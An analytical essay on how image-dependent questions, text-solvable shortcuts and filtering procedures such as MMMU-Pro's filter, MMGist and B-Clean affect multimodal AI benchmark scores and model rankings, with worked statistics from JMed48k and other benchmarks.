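Every SeePhys question has an image, but the same formula works with the experts' two groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro's total is 0.75 × 49.0 + 0.25 × 72.4, or 54.9%. If the image had been essential in one quarter of the questions instead of three quarters, the total would have been 66.6%.

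The best example of a benchmark that also includes text-only questions is *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 48,862 official questions from Japan's national licensing exams for 11 health professions, including physicians, dentists, pharmacists and nurses. Xun, Liu and colleagues tested 21 models on the five most recent years available for each exam. After they removed 93 questions with no usable official answer, 12,484 remained, of which 9,905 are text-only and 2,579 have images. Questions with images make up 20.7% of the total, but their share ranges from 4.3% in the nurse exam to 43.7% in the dentist exam.

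Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 89.3% on the text items and 57.7% on the image items. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 86.6% and 66.7%. The table shows the formula's results for these averages at three image shares.

| Image share | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (nurse exam) | 87.9% | 85.7% | Claude by 2.2 |
| 20.7% (all exams) | 82.8% | 82.5% | Claude by 0.3 |
| 43.7% (dentist exam) | 75.5% | 77.9% | Gemini by 2.4 |

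Claude leads Gemini by 2.7 points on text questions and trails it by 9.0 on image-dependent ones. If s is the share of image-dependent questions, the totals are equal when (1 − s) × 2.7 = s × 9.0, which gives s = 2.7/11.7, or about 23%. Claude ranks higher below that share, and Gemini ranks higher above it. The share can change the ranking only when one model is better on text and the other on images. If one model is better on both, the share affects only the size of its lead.

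These totals are illustrations, because the four scores are averages that count each profession equally and don't match any single exam. The real exam results follow the same pattern. Claude led on the nurse exam by 94.2% to 92.6%, and Gemini led on the dentist exam by 69.5% to 68.3%. On the physician exam, where 28.5% of items have images, the two nearly tied at 92.0% and 92.1%. The share of image items at which the models would tie also varies by exam. On the pharmacist exam, Claude trailed by 16 points on image items, which puts that share at about 12%. A quarter of the exam's items have images, so Gemini won by 2.4 points.

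Claude's text and image scores come from different questions, so the 31.6-point gap between them doesn't measure how much harder images make a question.

The formula also shows a problem with one of the paper's comparisons. A table that combines text and image items includes DeepSeek-R1, which accepts only text. Its combined scores are identical to its text-only scores in all 11 professions, so the image items evidently don't count for it. As a result, it averages 83.1% and passes all 55 exam sittings (11 professions, five years each). The open model Qwen3.5-VL-397B averages 82.6% and passes 53, even though it beat DeepSeek-R1 on the text items of every profession. If the image items counted as wrong, DeepSeek-R1 would score about 43% on the dentist exam instead of 75.6%, below the pass mark of around 65%.

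No share of image questions is right for every purpose. The shares in JMed48k have some authority because they reflect what the ministry that sets the exams thinks each profession should face. In a benchmark assembled from textbooks and websites, the share mostly depends on which questions were easy to collect. Reporting separate scores for text and image questions avoids having to choose a share, because readers can weight the scores to match their own use.

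### Four outcomes when the images go

Xun and colleagues reran 20 of the models on the 2,579 image items with the images removed and the text unchanged. They could not include DeepSeek-R1. For each model, every item falls into one of four groups. The examples in the table are Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on the 2021 physician exam.

| Outcome | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the image | p₁₁ | A chart grades kidney disease. The question asks what its horizontal axis measures, which is textbook knowledge (protein in the urine). |
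| Right only with the image | p₁₀ | A graph shows hormone levels around childbirth. The model recognised prolactin from the surges after birth. Without the graph, it chose a different hormone. |
| Right only without the image | p₀₁ | A 25-day-old baby vomits but is gaining weight. From the text, the model correctly chose to lay the baby on its right side. With the X-ray study, it thought it saw a twisted bowel and chose emergency surgery. |
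| Wrong both times | p₀₀ | Asked which part of the heart looks abnormal on a CT scan, the model named one wrong chamber with the scan and another without it. |

The usual measures follow from these four shares:

accuracy with the image = p₁₁ + p₁₀

accuracy without it = p₁₁ + p₀₁

image gain = p₁₀ − p₀₁

p₁₀ is the share of image items that the model answers correctly only with the image. The image gain is p₁₀ minus the share that it answers correctly only without the image.

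| Model | Right both times | Only with image | Only without | Wrong both times | Image gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.5% | 24.9% | 4.5% | 15.1% | +20.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 22.2% | 5.2% | 26.9% | +17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.2% | 12.2% | 7.5% | 33.1% | +4.7 |
| Hulu-Med 4B | 14.8% | 8.3% | 8.0% | 68.9% | +0.3 |
| Hulu-Med 14B | 24.7% | 8.7% | 9.7% | 56.8% | −1.0 |

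The table helps explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash swapped places. Without the images, Claude scored 54.7% on these items and Gemini 50.8%, so Claude kept its advantage on text. With the images, Gemini scored 67.8% and Claude 59.4%. Gemini's lead on the image items therefore came from the images, not from the questions happening to suit it.

The two Hulu-Med models were built for medicine. Including the images raised Hulu-Med 4B's accuracy by only 0.3 points, but it changed the outcome on 16.3% of the items, with 8.3% going from wrong to right and 8.0% from right to wrong.

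Those changes could mean that the model reads the images and they mislead it as often as they help, or that it barely reads them and any change to the input tips some uncertain answers in either direction. To distinguish between these explanations, Xun and colleagues looked at 185 multiple-choice items whose answer options are themselves pictures. A model that can't read the pictures would be right 20.4% of the time by guessing. The commercial models averaged 58.6%, the general open models 43.8%, and the eight medical models 19.8%.

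The result is strong evidence that the medical models couldn't use images of this kind, but Xun and colleagues go further than it supports when they conclude that the models weren't reading the images at all. Matching a picture to an option letter is a different task from finding something on a chest X-ray. One medical model, Lingshu 32B, gained 7.5 points from the images overall, more than Claude did. Some of the medical models also often answered in the wrong format on these 185 items, or kept picking the same letter, which would lower their scores even if they could use the images.

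Refusals distort the four outcomes as well. Without the images, GPT-5 declined to answer 11.2% of the items and GPT-5 mini 20.3%, usually explaining that the figure was missing. In the main results, a refusal counts as a wrong answer, which inflates the image gain. When the researchers told the models to guess, the models got about 25% of the refused items right, only slightly better than chance.

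| How refusals count | GPT-5, image gain | GPT-5 mini, image gain |
|---|---|---|
| As wrong answers | +22.9 | +23.1 |
| Left out of the calculation | +17.0 | +12.2 |
| At the accuracy of the forced guesses | +20.1 | +18.1 |

GPT-5 mini gains slightly more from the images than GPT-5 does under the first method and clearly less under the other two. The third row gives the best estimate of how much the images help, because it compares answers with and without the image on every item.

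### Exams and kinds of image

The image gain varied much more between professions than between most of the commercial models. The table gives the average for the six commercial models on five of the exams. The last column is the product of the image gain and the image share, and this product is the number of points the images added to the exam total.

| Exam | Image items | Image share | With images | Without | Image gain | Points added to the total |
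|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 568 | 28.5% | 87.5% | 81.8% | +5.7 | 1.6 |
| Dentist | 771 | 43.7% | 57.2% | 49.2% | +8.0 | 3.5 |
| Pharmacist | 430 | 25.0% | 76.5% | 45.0% | +31.6 | 7.9 |
| Nurse | 51 | 4.3% | 70.3% | 35.0% | +35.3 | 1.5 |
| Public health nurse | 36 | 6.6% | 72.2% | 32.4% | +39.8 | 2.6 |

The dentist exam has by far the most images, but images raised the total score more than twice as much on the pharmacist exam. On the nurse exam, a model without access to the images would do badly on the image questions but lose only about 1.5 points overall. Neither the share of image questions nor the gain from images on those questions is enough to show how much a total score depends on images.

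Much of the difference between the exams comes from the kinds of image they contain. Charts, tables and chemical structures make up 81% of the pharmacist exam's image items and 97% of the public health nurse exam's. The physician exam uses many X-rays and scans, and the dentist exam uses many clinical photographs.

| Kind of image | Items | With images | Without | Image gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
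| Chemical structure | 126 | 75.1% | 37.0% | +38.1 |
| Chart, graph or table | 678 | 69.5% | 45.1% | +24.4 |
| Diagram | 333 | 62.1% | 42.1% | +20.0 |
| Microscope image | 122 | 80.1% | 64.9% | +15.2 |
| Heart trace or similar signal | 99 | 74.6% | 62.3% | +12.3 |
| X-ray or other scan | 482 | 77.3% | 68.1% | +9.2 |
| Clinical photograph | 693 | 62.7% | 55.1% | +7.6 |
| Endoscopy | 43 | 80.2% | 79.5% | +0.8 |

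A medical question usually describes the patient before presenting the photograph, and the description often points to the diagnosis. One item in the physician exam is about a 43-year-old woman with a red right eye who has had no injury or surgery and has no symptoms or discharge. Even without the attached photograph, these facts favour the correct answer, a burst surface blood vessel, over the other options, including a contagious eye infection. The text of a question about a chart or a molecule usually specifies what to find in the image without describing it, so it gives the solver little to reason from.

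Xun and colleagues attribute the small gains from images on both the physician and dentist exams to questions that can be answered without them. This explanation fits the physician exam well, since the models scored 81.8% without the images and had little left to gain. It fits the dentist exam less well. The models scored only 49.2% without the images and 57.2% with them, so many of those questions probably need the photograph and the models couldn't get the answer from it. A small image gain can mean that the questions don't depend on their images or that the models can't read them, and only the accuracy with the image helps to distinguish these cases.

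Xun and colleagues report that on 52 pharmacy items with chemical structures as the answer options, no model got more than 9.6% right, where guessing would give 16.7%. They conclude that none of the models can reliably read such structures. This result is hard to believe because the commercial models scored 75.1% on the 126 chemistry items as a whole. If the 52 items are among those 126, the commercial models must have got at least about 40% of the 52 right, even with a perfect score on the rest. A fault in how the scoring program matched answers to options seems more likely than all the models doing worse than chance.

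### Fewer items, wider margins

An accuracy measured on a limited number of items is an estimate. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar items, is

standard error = √(a × (1 − a) / N)

where a is the accuracy and N the number of items. A model that scores 50% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If only 20% of the items depend on their images, just 200 of them bear on whether the model can use images, and the standard error on those is 3.5 points. The usual 95% range, about two standard errors either way, widens from 47–53% to 43–57%. To get the smaller error on the dependent items, the benchmark would need 5,000 items in total.

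It might seem better, then, to compare models on the full 1,000. But the other 800 items also dilute the difference between the models. Suppose that two models are equally good on those 800 and that one is 10 points better on the 200. Their totals differ by only 2 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of a difference between two scores is √2 times larger than that of one score:

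| Compared on | Difference | Standard error of the difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 items | 2 points | 2.2 points | 0.9 |
| The 200 dependent items | 10 points | 5.0 points | 2.0 |

The difference is too small to distinguish from noise on the full benchmark, but barely detectable on the 200 image-dependent items. In general, when two models differ only on the dependent items, comparing them on those items alone multiplies the ratio of the difference to its standard error by 1/√s, where s is now the share of dependent items. For s = 20%, the factor is 2.2.

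Some of the JMed48k exams have far fewer than 200 image items. The 39.8-point gain on the public health nurse exam comes from 36 questions. The standard error of an image gain depends on how many items changed in either direction:

standard error of the gain = √((p₁₀ + p₀₁ − (p₁₀ − p₀₁)²) / N)

For the public health nurse exam, p₁₀ is 42.1% and p₀₁ is 2.3%. The standard error is about 9 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 22 to 57 points. For the physician exam, the standard error is only 1.4 points. These figures treat the average of six models as one model's result, which probably overstates the error a little. Xun and colleagues stress that the gain varies "sevenfold" between the two exams. The images clearly matter more on the nurse exam, but the factor of seven is rough. The 31.6-point gain on the pharmacist exam rests on 430 items and is a safer figure to quote.

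### What a score on Humanity's Last Exam can show about images

The share of image-dependent questions matters most when a benchmark is known for something other than its images. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts in over a hundred subjects. About 14% require the solver to understand both text and an image. Developers sometimes test new models only on the 2,158 questions without images, omitting the 342 with images. Xiang and colleagues counted 28 images for the 230 physics questions.

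Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which had tools to help it. That is a very strong result on an exam where the best multimodal model scored 8.0% in the original paper. But it is compatible with any accuracy at all on the image questions:

if the model got every image question wrong: text accuracy = 74.2 / 0.863 = 86.0%

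if it got every image question right: text accuracy = (74.2 − 13.7) / 0.863 = 70.1%

Neither extreme is plausible for a model that does well on other image benchmarks, but the total score can't rule out either. A model could score 86.3% without answering any image question correctly, and even a model that scores 95% could have answered only about 63% of the image questions correctly.

Scoring the 342 image questions directly is much better than calculating image accuracy from the total and text-only scores. Direct scoring has a standard error of at most 2.7 points. The calculation requires dividing by the image share of 13.7%, which turns a one-point error in the total into an error of about seven points in image accuracy.

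Mixing full-exam scores with text-only scores also makes models hard to compare. In the main results of Phan and colleagues, most models are scored on all 2,500 questions, but DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, marked with an asterisk, were given no images and are scored only on the text questions. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the full exam. If it missed every image question, it got 9.3% of the text questions right, so its text-only score can't be higher than that. o3-mini, with 13.4%, therefore did better than o1 on text, while DeepSeek-R1, with 8.5%, could have done better or worse. Phan and colleagues give text-only scores for all the models in an appendix, and those are the right scores for this comparison.

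Even separate scores for image and text-only questions wouldn't show how much harder the images make the exam. A question with an image could enter the exam only if four leading models failed it, and a text-only question only if those four and two more failed it. The builders didn't check whether the models failed an image question because they couldn't read the picture or because they didn't know the subject. The selection may therefore favour pictures that the models of late 2024 found hard to read, and a newer model with better vision could then improve quickly on the image questions without knowing any more about the subjects.

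### Reporting the two kinds of result apart

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the October technical report on a model small enough to run on a user's own device, gives a Humanity's Last Exam score for the 2,158 text-only questions. It reports results on questions with images separately, using benchmarks such as MMMU-Pro. The Humanity's Last Exam score therefore doesn't depend on how well the model handles images, while a score on the full exam partly does.

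A score on only the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam can't be ranked against a score on the full exam. A model with 60% on the text questions could score anywhere from 51.8% to 65.5% on the full exam, depending on how it does on the image questions. The difference between a model's Humanity's Last Exam and MMMU-Pro scores doesn't show how well it handles images either, because the two exams have different questions.

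The separation also depends on the image benchmark. In the tests by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 answered 48% of MMMU-Pro's questions without the images, although the Muse Glimmer report describes the benchmark as filtered to remove any question that text-only models can answer, which would put the image-dependent share close to 100%. The mixing formula therefore also applies within MMMU-Pro, with the text-solvable questions in place of the text items, and a single MMMU-Pro score leaves the same uncertainty about how the model used the images.

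## What happens when text-solvable questions are removed

Benchmark builders can delete the questions that models answer without the image, so that the score depends on the rest. They have to decide which models try the questions, how many tries each model gets, and how often it must be right before a question is deleted. If they require many correct answers, many questions that can be solved from the text will remain, but if they require only a few, they will also delete good questions that a model happened to guess.

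### Four text-only models, ten tries each

Yue and colleagues made MMMU-Pro in 2024 after noticing that text-only models could answer some MMMU questions. One question shows a cartoon and asks which group gave the strongest support to the Grange. The Grange was an organisation of American farmers, so a model can use that fact to pick "Western farmers" without the cartoon. Another question asks for the labels of the five stages in a drawing of a virus infecting a bacterium. The response from Llama 3 70B, an open text-only model, included a note that it couldn't see the image but gave the correct option, which lists the stages in their standard order.

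The filter worked as follows:

1. Four open text-only models answered the MMMU questions ten times each. They had to answer even when they said they needed the image.
2. A model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times.
3. The researchers dropped every question that at least three of the four models could answer.
4. They drew 1,800 of the remaining questions at random, 60 for each of the 30 subjects.
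5. Human experts, helped by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, raised the number of options from four to ten. They also threw out 70 questions with no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.

The extra options were necessary because text-only models could still use hints in the original four. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU's validation set, 64.7% on the filtered questions with the original options, and 54.0% with the longer lists. Random guessing scores 24.9% with the original options and 12.8% with the longer lists. After correcting for chance, GPT-4o's scores are about 60%, 53% and 47%, so filtering the questions lowered its score about as much as adding options did.

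### Easy questions and broken ones

*MMGist* applies a longer sequence of filters to 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, including MMMU and MMMU-Pro. In the first filter, five models from different companies answered each question eight times without the image. The filter removed yes/no questions with an average score above 80% across the 40 attempts, and other questions with an average above 50%.

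| Stage | What the researchers removed | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-solvable | Questions the five models usually answered without the image | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Saturated | Questions that 12 models, with the image, answered correctly more than 90% of the time on average | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Defective | Questions with a wrong answer key, an ambiguous wording or answers that the grading program misjudged | 1,569 | 7,262 |

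A saturated question is one that both weak and strong models nearly always answer correctly. It raises every score and costs money to run, but does almost nothing to show which model is better. About half of the questions in the original pool were saturated.

Defective questions take more work to find because they look like hard ones. Of the 695 questions in the pool that none of the 12 models ever answered correctly, 27.8% turned out to be faulty. The researchers therefore wrote five rules to flag suspicious questions, such as those where most answers agreed with each other but not with the answer key. The rules flagged 5,477 of the 8,831 remaining questions. Five strong models judged each of these, saw one another's verdicts and voted again. Human experts then checked every question that at least three of the five considered faulty.

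The 1,569 defective questions made up 18% of those that had passed the first two filters. The filters probably helped make this rate so high. When an answer key is wrong, models rarely match it with or without the image, so the question passes both filters, while sound but easy questions are removed. Builders who remove only the text-solvable questions are left with a smaller benchmark in which defective questions make up a larger share.

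The share of questions that remained ranged from 15.7% for MMMU to 96.0% for ZeroBench, a set of visual questions intended to be impossible for the models of early 2025. The 84% removed from MMMU included saturated and defective questions as well as those solvable from the text. In CountBench, which asks how many objects are in a photograph, saturation alone removed 74.1% of the questions left after the text-only test.

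### Pruning in rounds

Brown and colleagues give each question a bias score, the probability that a text-only model assigns to the correct answer after training on the rest of the test. Their procedure, Iterative Bias Pruning, removes a small batch of the questions with the highest scores, retrains the model on the remaining ones, and recalculates their scores. It repeats these steps until it has removed a set number of questions or no score is above a chosen threshold.

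Repeated training matters because each removal changes the patterns in the remaining questions, and a single pass would miss the new ones. For example, if the first batch removed consists mostly of counting questions with the answer "2", then "3" may become the most common answer and so the best guess.

They tried the procedure on VSI-Bench, the benchmark of questions about filmed rooms, using the random forest to calculate the scores. The procedure removed 937 of the 3,056 questions (30.7%). Counting questions lost the most (36.8%), and questions about the order in which objects appear lost the least (26.2%). The researchers then repeated their LLaVA-Video-7B experiment on the pruned version, again testing the model before and after training it on new questions from the same templates.

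| LLaVA-Video-7B | Original: with video | Original: without | Gap | Pruned: with video | Pruned: without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.6 |

Pruning worked as intended for the trained model, whose score without the video fell by 12.7 points. The gap hardly changed for the untrained model because it had not yet learned the patterns that pruning targets.

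A model can still raise its score on the pruned version by learning those patterns. Training raised the score with video by 17.4 points and the score without video by 11.7, about two thirds as much. On the original version, the gain without video was more than nine tenths of the gain with video.

### Deleting whatever any model got right

Asadi and colleagues use a much stricter rule. Their procedure, B-Clean, prepares a benchmark for comparing one particular group of models:

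1. Run every model in the group on the whole benchmark without images, and without mentioning that the images are missing.
2. Delete each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and on the benchmark's training set, if it has one, and delete the questions that this model gets right.
4. Run the group on the remaining questions with the images.

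B-Clean, run without the optional step, removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. The arrows in the table show each model's accuracy with images before and after the removal.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
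| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Scores fell sharply on MicroVQA. Even when given the microscope images, the three models did about as well as random guessing, which would get 20% of its five-option questions right.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MMMU-Pro stayed steady after B-Clean deleted 1,302 questions, which is hard to explain. The counts imply that it answered about 68% of the deleted questions correctly with images and 66% without them. Images should have helped on the other 34% as much as they helped on the questions B-Clean kept. The scores before and after cleaning may come from runs that aren't comparable.

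Asadi and colleagues state that a high deletion rate doesn't mean the benchmark is bad, since leaked questions and the statistics of a field, such as how common a disease is, can help a model answer correctly. They also warn that the new scores are relative and can't be compared with the score of a model that took no part in the cleaning, because the cleaning didn't remove the questions that model can answer from the text.

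### How much of the deletion is luck

B-Clean treats one correct answer from one model as proof that a question doesn't need its image. Asadi and colleagues don't estimate how many sound questions this costs, but it is easy to work out for an idealised case. Suppose that the text gives no help at all and three models each pick one of k options at random. A question survives only if all three miss, so

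share deleted by luck = 1 − (1 − 1/k)³

That is 58% with four options, 49% with five and 27% with ten. B-Clean would delete about half of a perfect five-option benchmark.

The real models were not guessing blindly, since they scored between 32% and 50% without images. But the counts reveal something about what they were doing. If the wording of a question gives away its answer, all three models should tend to get it right, and the three sets of correct answers should overlap heavily. If the sets were unrelated, the share deleted would follow from the three text-only accuracies. For MicroVQA, that is

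1 − (1 − 0.438) × (1 − 0.449) × (1 − 0.321) = 79%

and B-Clean deleted 77%. So the three models were right on nearly unrelated sets of questions. That would happen if the text lets a model rule out some of the options on most questions, and the model then guesses among the others. It would also happen if each model remembered different questions from its training data. In the first case, which seems likelier for MicroVQA, the deleted questions are much like the ones that stayed, and luck decided most of the sorting. The models agreed more on the other two benchmarks, where unrelated successes would have removed 82% of MedXpertQA-MM and 85% of MMMU-Pro, against actual figures of 74% and 75%. Some of those questions probably are solvable from the text.

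Luck also distorts the scores on the remaining questions, which are the ones every model in the group got wrong without the image. A model that ignored the image and repeated its earlier answers would score 0%, and one that guessed afresh would score at chance level. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is 37 correct answers out of 240, where random guessing would give 48. The shortfall is a little under two standard errors, so it could be noise, but it would also be expected if the model sometimes repeated its earlier wrong answers when it couldn't interpret the image.

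Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, saw a similar effect in a model that was not used for the cleaning. They ran B-Clean with two open models on two benchmarks of questions about traffic accident videos, keeping 701 of 2,453 questions in MM-AU and 2,709 of 6,000 in VRU-Accident. They then tested a third open model, LLaVA-OneVision-8B, without the videos. Before the cleaning, it scored about 25 points above chance on both benchmarks. Afterwards, it scored 5.0 points below chance on MM-AU and 3.2 below on VRU-Accident.

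Every question in MM-AU asks for the cause of the accident, and the same wording is the correct answer to 234 of them. Models tend to choose familiar wording, so removing the questions they get right this way leaves the ones where that habit fails. The text of the cleaned benchmark therefore still carries information about the answers, but it now steers models toward wrong ones.

Repeated tries reduce the role of luck if a model's guesses vary. The next table gives the share of four-option questions that each rule would delete if the text were no help. These shares are calculated from the rules and do not appear in any of the papers.

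| Rule | Models guess afresh on every try | Each model repeats its first guess |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro: three of four models right on more than five of ten tries | under 0.01% | 5% |
| MMGist: average above 50% over five models with eight tries each | 0.02% | 10% |
| B-Clean: any of three models right on its only try | 58% | 58% |

Real models fall somewhere between the two columns. The demanding rules fail to remove questions that are partly solvable without the image. For example, MMGist keeps a four-option question that models answer correctly 45% of the time without the image, although random guessing would succeed only 25% of the time.

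Korkut and colleagues propose a graded score as a compromise. It adds up how confident three text-only models are when they answer correctly, so a lucky guess made with low confidence counts for little. It then subtracts how much the video raises the probability that two vision-language models assign to the correct answer. Removing the high-scoring questions left 836 in MM-AU. The video then added 7.4 points for LLaVA-OneVision, which it had not helped before. However, the method selects questions on which the video helps two particular models, so it favours what those models can already see. LLaVA-OneVision also still scored 10.4 points above chance without the video.

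### Whether the ranking changes

Many people use a benchmark only to find out which model is better, and for them a filter matters if it changes the order. Here the evidence seems to conflict. B-Clean changed the order of its three models on two of three benchmarks. MMGist's researchers compared 27 models on the full pool and on the filtered set, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.98. This is a measure of how similar two rankings are, and with n models it equals

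ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of the squared changes in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

so identical rankings give 1. The number depends heavily on n. If two neighbours swap places among 27 models, ρ is still 0.9994. If two neighbours swap among three models, ρ drops to 0.5.

Both changes under B-Clean swapped second and third place, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 0.4 points apart before the cleaning and 2.0 points (ten questions) apart after it. On MMMU-Pro, five questions separate them after the cleaning. The standard error of such differences is about 3 points, so neither new order means much. The larger change is that GPT-5.1 lost the 8.0-point lead it had over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full MMMU-Pro, though this depends on Gemini 2.5 Pro's puzzling scores.

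Two things make MMGist's 0.98 less reassuring. The 7,262 kept questions make up nearly a third of the full pool of 23,250, so the two rankings are partly based on the same questions. A cleaner test would compare the rankings on the kept questions and on the 15,988 deleted ones. The models also range from very small to among the strongest available, scoring from 39.7% to 77.3% on the full pool, so almost any set of questions would put most of them in the same order.

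Models with similar scores did change places. GPT-5 ranked fifth on the full pool, 0.4 points ahead of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but eighth on the filtered set, 4.3 points behind it. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 18th to 22nd. For the top eight models alone, the published ranks have a correlation of 0.83. Yue and colleagues' results for MMMU-Pro fit this pattern. None of their 22 models moved more than two places between MMMU and the ten-option version with typed questions, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less than a point apart at the top, swapped places.

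MMGist also reports that the filtered set separates models 78% better, as measured by the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by the mean score. The mean fell from 62.0 to 41.7, which would raise this ratio even if the models were no further apart. The standard deviation itself rose 20%, from about 9.6 to 11.5 points.

The correlation between two model rankings tends to be higher when the ranked models also helped choose the questions. Kang and Lee (2026), in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, reduced 43 benchmarks from 386,324 questions to 9,377. On the smaller set, the ranking of 30 models had a correlation of 0.959 with their reference ranking. When they chose the questions using 15 of the models and ranked the other 15, the average correlation was 0.892. Their cleaning step removes text-solvable questions, but their reference ranking comes from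 the cleaned pool, so the experiment can't show whether that step changes the ranking.

The choice of filtering model may matter less. The nine models tested on *TokenSwap*, a benchmark that replaces words in a text with pictures, ranked in the same order after the benchmark was rebuilt with GPT-5-mini instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash as the filter.

### Narrower coverage and ageing

A filtered benchmark covers less. B-Clean left 428 MMMU-Pro questions, about 14 for each of the 30 subjects, which is far too few to compare models by subject. Filtering also affects some abilities more than others. Iterative pruning cut more than a third of VSI-Bench's counting questions. In MMGist, the models' average fell from 72.9% to 40.3% on expert-knowledge questions, but only from 31.1% to 22.5% on visual logic. Saturated questions are useless for ranking strong models, but they could still reveal that a new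 model has lost a basic skill.

Filtering also becomes less effective as newer models appear. Yue and colleagues used open models from 2024 to choose the questions in MMMU-Pro, and the leading models of late 2025 answered 45% to 50% of them without images. Some of those correct answers may come from questions that leaked into training data. MMGist's researchers warn that questions that separate today's models may also become saturated, and they suggest filtering again with newer models. Each new round produces a different benchmark, though, so old scores can't be compared with new ones.

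At the cleaning stage, Ok and colleagues keep the questions that every model gets wrong, because later models may solve them. To test how well a selection lasts, they chose five benchmarks using the oldest 132 models on a public leaderboard, then added newer models until there were 203. The ranking of models on the five benchmarks kept a correlation of about 0.99 with their ranking on the full set of benchmarks. This is good evidence about choosing whole benchmarks, but not about choosing individual questions, whose text-solvability changes as models improve.

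B-Clean avoids the ageing problem because each comparison starts with a new filter, but it leaves too few questions when there are many models. If the models only guess among five options, the share of questions that remains is 0.8ⁿ for n models, which is 51% for three, 11% for ten and about 1% for twenty. With 27 models, the number in the MMGist comparison, two or three of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions would remain.

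## How to test whether both text and image are needed

Removing the questions that models can answer from the text alone leaves questions that need their images, but some of those may not need their text. MMStar, for example, includes only questions that require the image. *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on MMStar. When the models got the right questions with the wrong images, their majority answer was right 23% of the time, which is about chance, but when they got the right images with the wrong questions, it was right 34% of the time.

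A model can do this because a picture and a set of answer options often reveal what the question must have been. In one of the paper's examples, an image shows two creatures, and the options are "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory". The original question asked how the creatures are related. When that question was replaced with one about the location of a giraffe, the model still chose "symbiotic", the right answer to the original question. This item depends on its image, but it isn't a joint item because the model can answer it without the question. A correct answer is therefore no evidence that the model can combine words and pictures.

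### Replacing the question, the image or both

Madaan and colleagues tested 23 benchmarks. They ran each item in four forms and always graded the response against the item's original answer:

1. Normal: the question with its own image.
2. Text only: the question with an image from another item.
3. Image only: the image with a question from another item.
4. Both replaced: a question and an image that both come from other items.

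Replacing both inputs measures the chance level directly. The researchers used real text and images from other items as replacements because models don't normally receive blank images or empty prompts. Their main results are majority votes of three open Cambrian-1 models from 2024, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

The four scores also show how much a model gains from having the right question and the right image together:

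interaction = (normal − image only) − (text only − both replaced)

The first bracket is the gain from the right question when the image is right, and the second is the gain when the image is wrong. If the two inputs contributed separately, these gains would be equal and the interaction would be zero. The last column of the table is calculated from the other four.

| Benchmark | Normal | Text only | Image only | Both replaced | Interaction |
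|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 77% | 61% | 30% | 26% | 12 |
| MMMU (college exams) | 45% | 38% | 31% | 27% | 3 |
| MMBench (general test, English) | 84% | 37% | 72% | 31% | 6 |
| MMStar (filtered to need the image) | 50% | 23% | 34% | 24% | 17 |
| TextVQA (writing in photographs) | 76% | 12% | 20% | 0% | 44 |
| POPE (is an object in the photograph?) | 90% | 56% | 50% | 50% | 34 |
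| COCO (counting and relative location) | 80% | 26% | 28% | 26% | 52 |

On AI2D, the text alone beat random inputs by 34.9 points. On MMBench, the image alone beat them by 41 points, and adding the right question raised the score by only 12 more. Madaan and colleagues found only four benchmarks that mainly need both inputs: MME, POPE, COCO and V\*. MME and POPE include questions about the same image with opposite answers, "yes" and "no", so a model that ignores either input will get about half of them wrong.

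Even these four contain shortcuts. *NaturalBench* (2024), which introduces a benchmark of paired photographs, reports that in MME the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time. The Cambrian models hadn't learned this pattern, but a model trained on similar questions could use it.

COCO's place on the list is partly due to averaging, which cancels out two opposite differences. On its questions about relative location, the models scored 54% from the text alone, against 32% with both inputs replaced. On its counting questions, they scored 4% from the text alone, against 22% with both replaced. They probably scored only 4% because they looked for the named object in the wrong photograph, found none and answered accordingly. That is reasonable, but it makes the interaction look larger than it is.

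Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Beyond Correct Answers*, when they studied how two kinds of label in a prompt affect each other. On one test of eight images, the labels had a positive interaction of 7.8 points for GPT-4.1-mini, even though the model did no better with both labels than with neither. The interaction was positive because each label on its own lowered accuracy. An interaction therefore needs to be read together with the scores used to calculate it.

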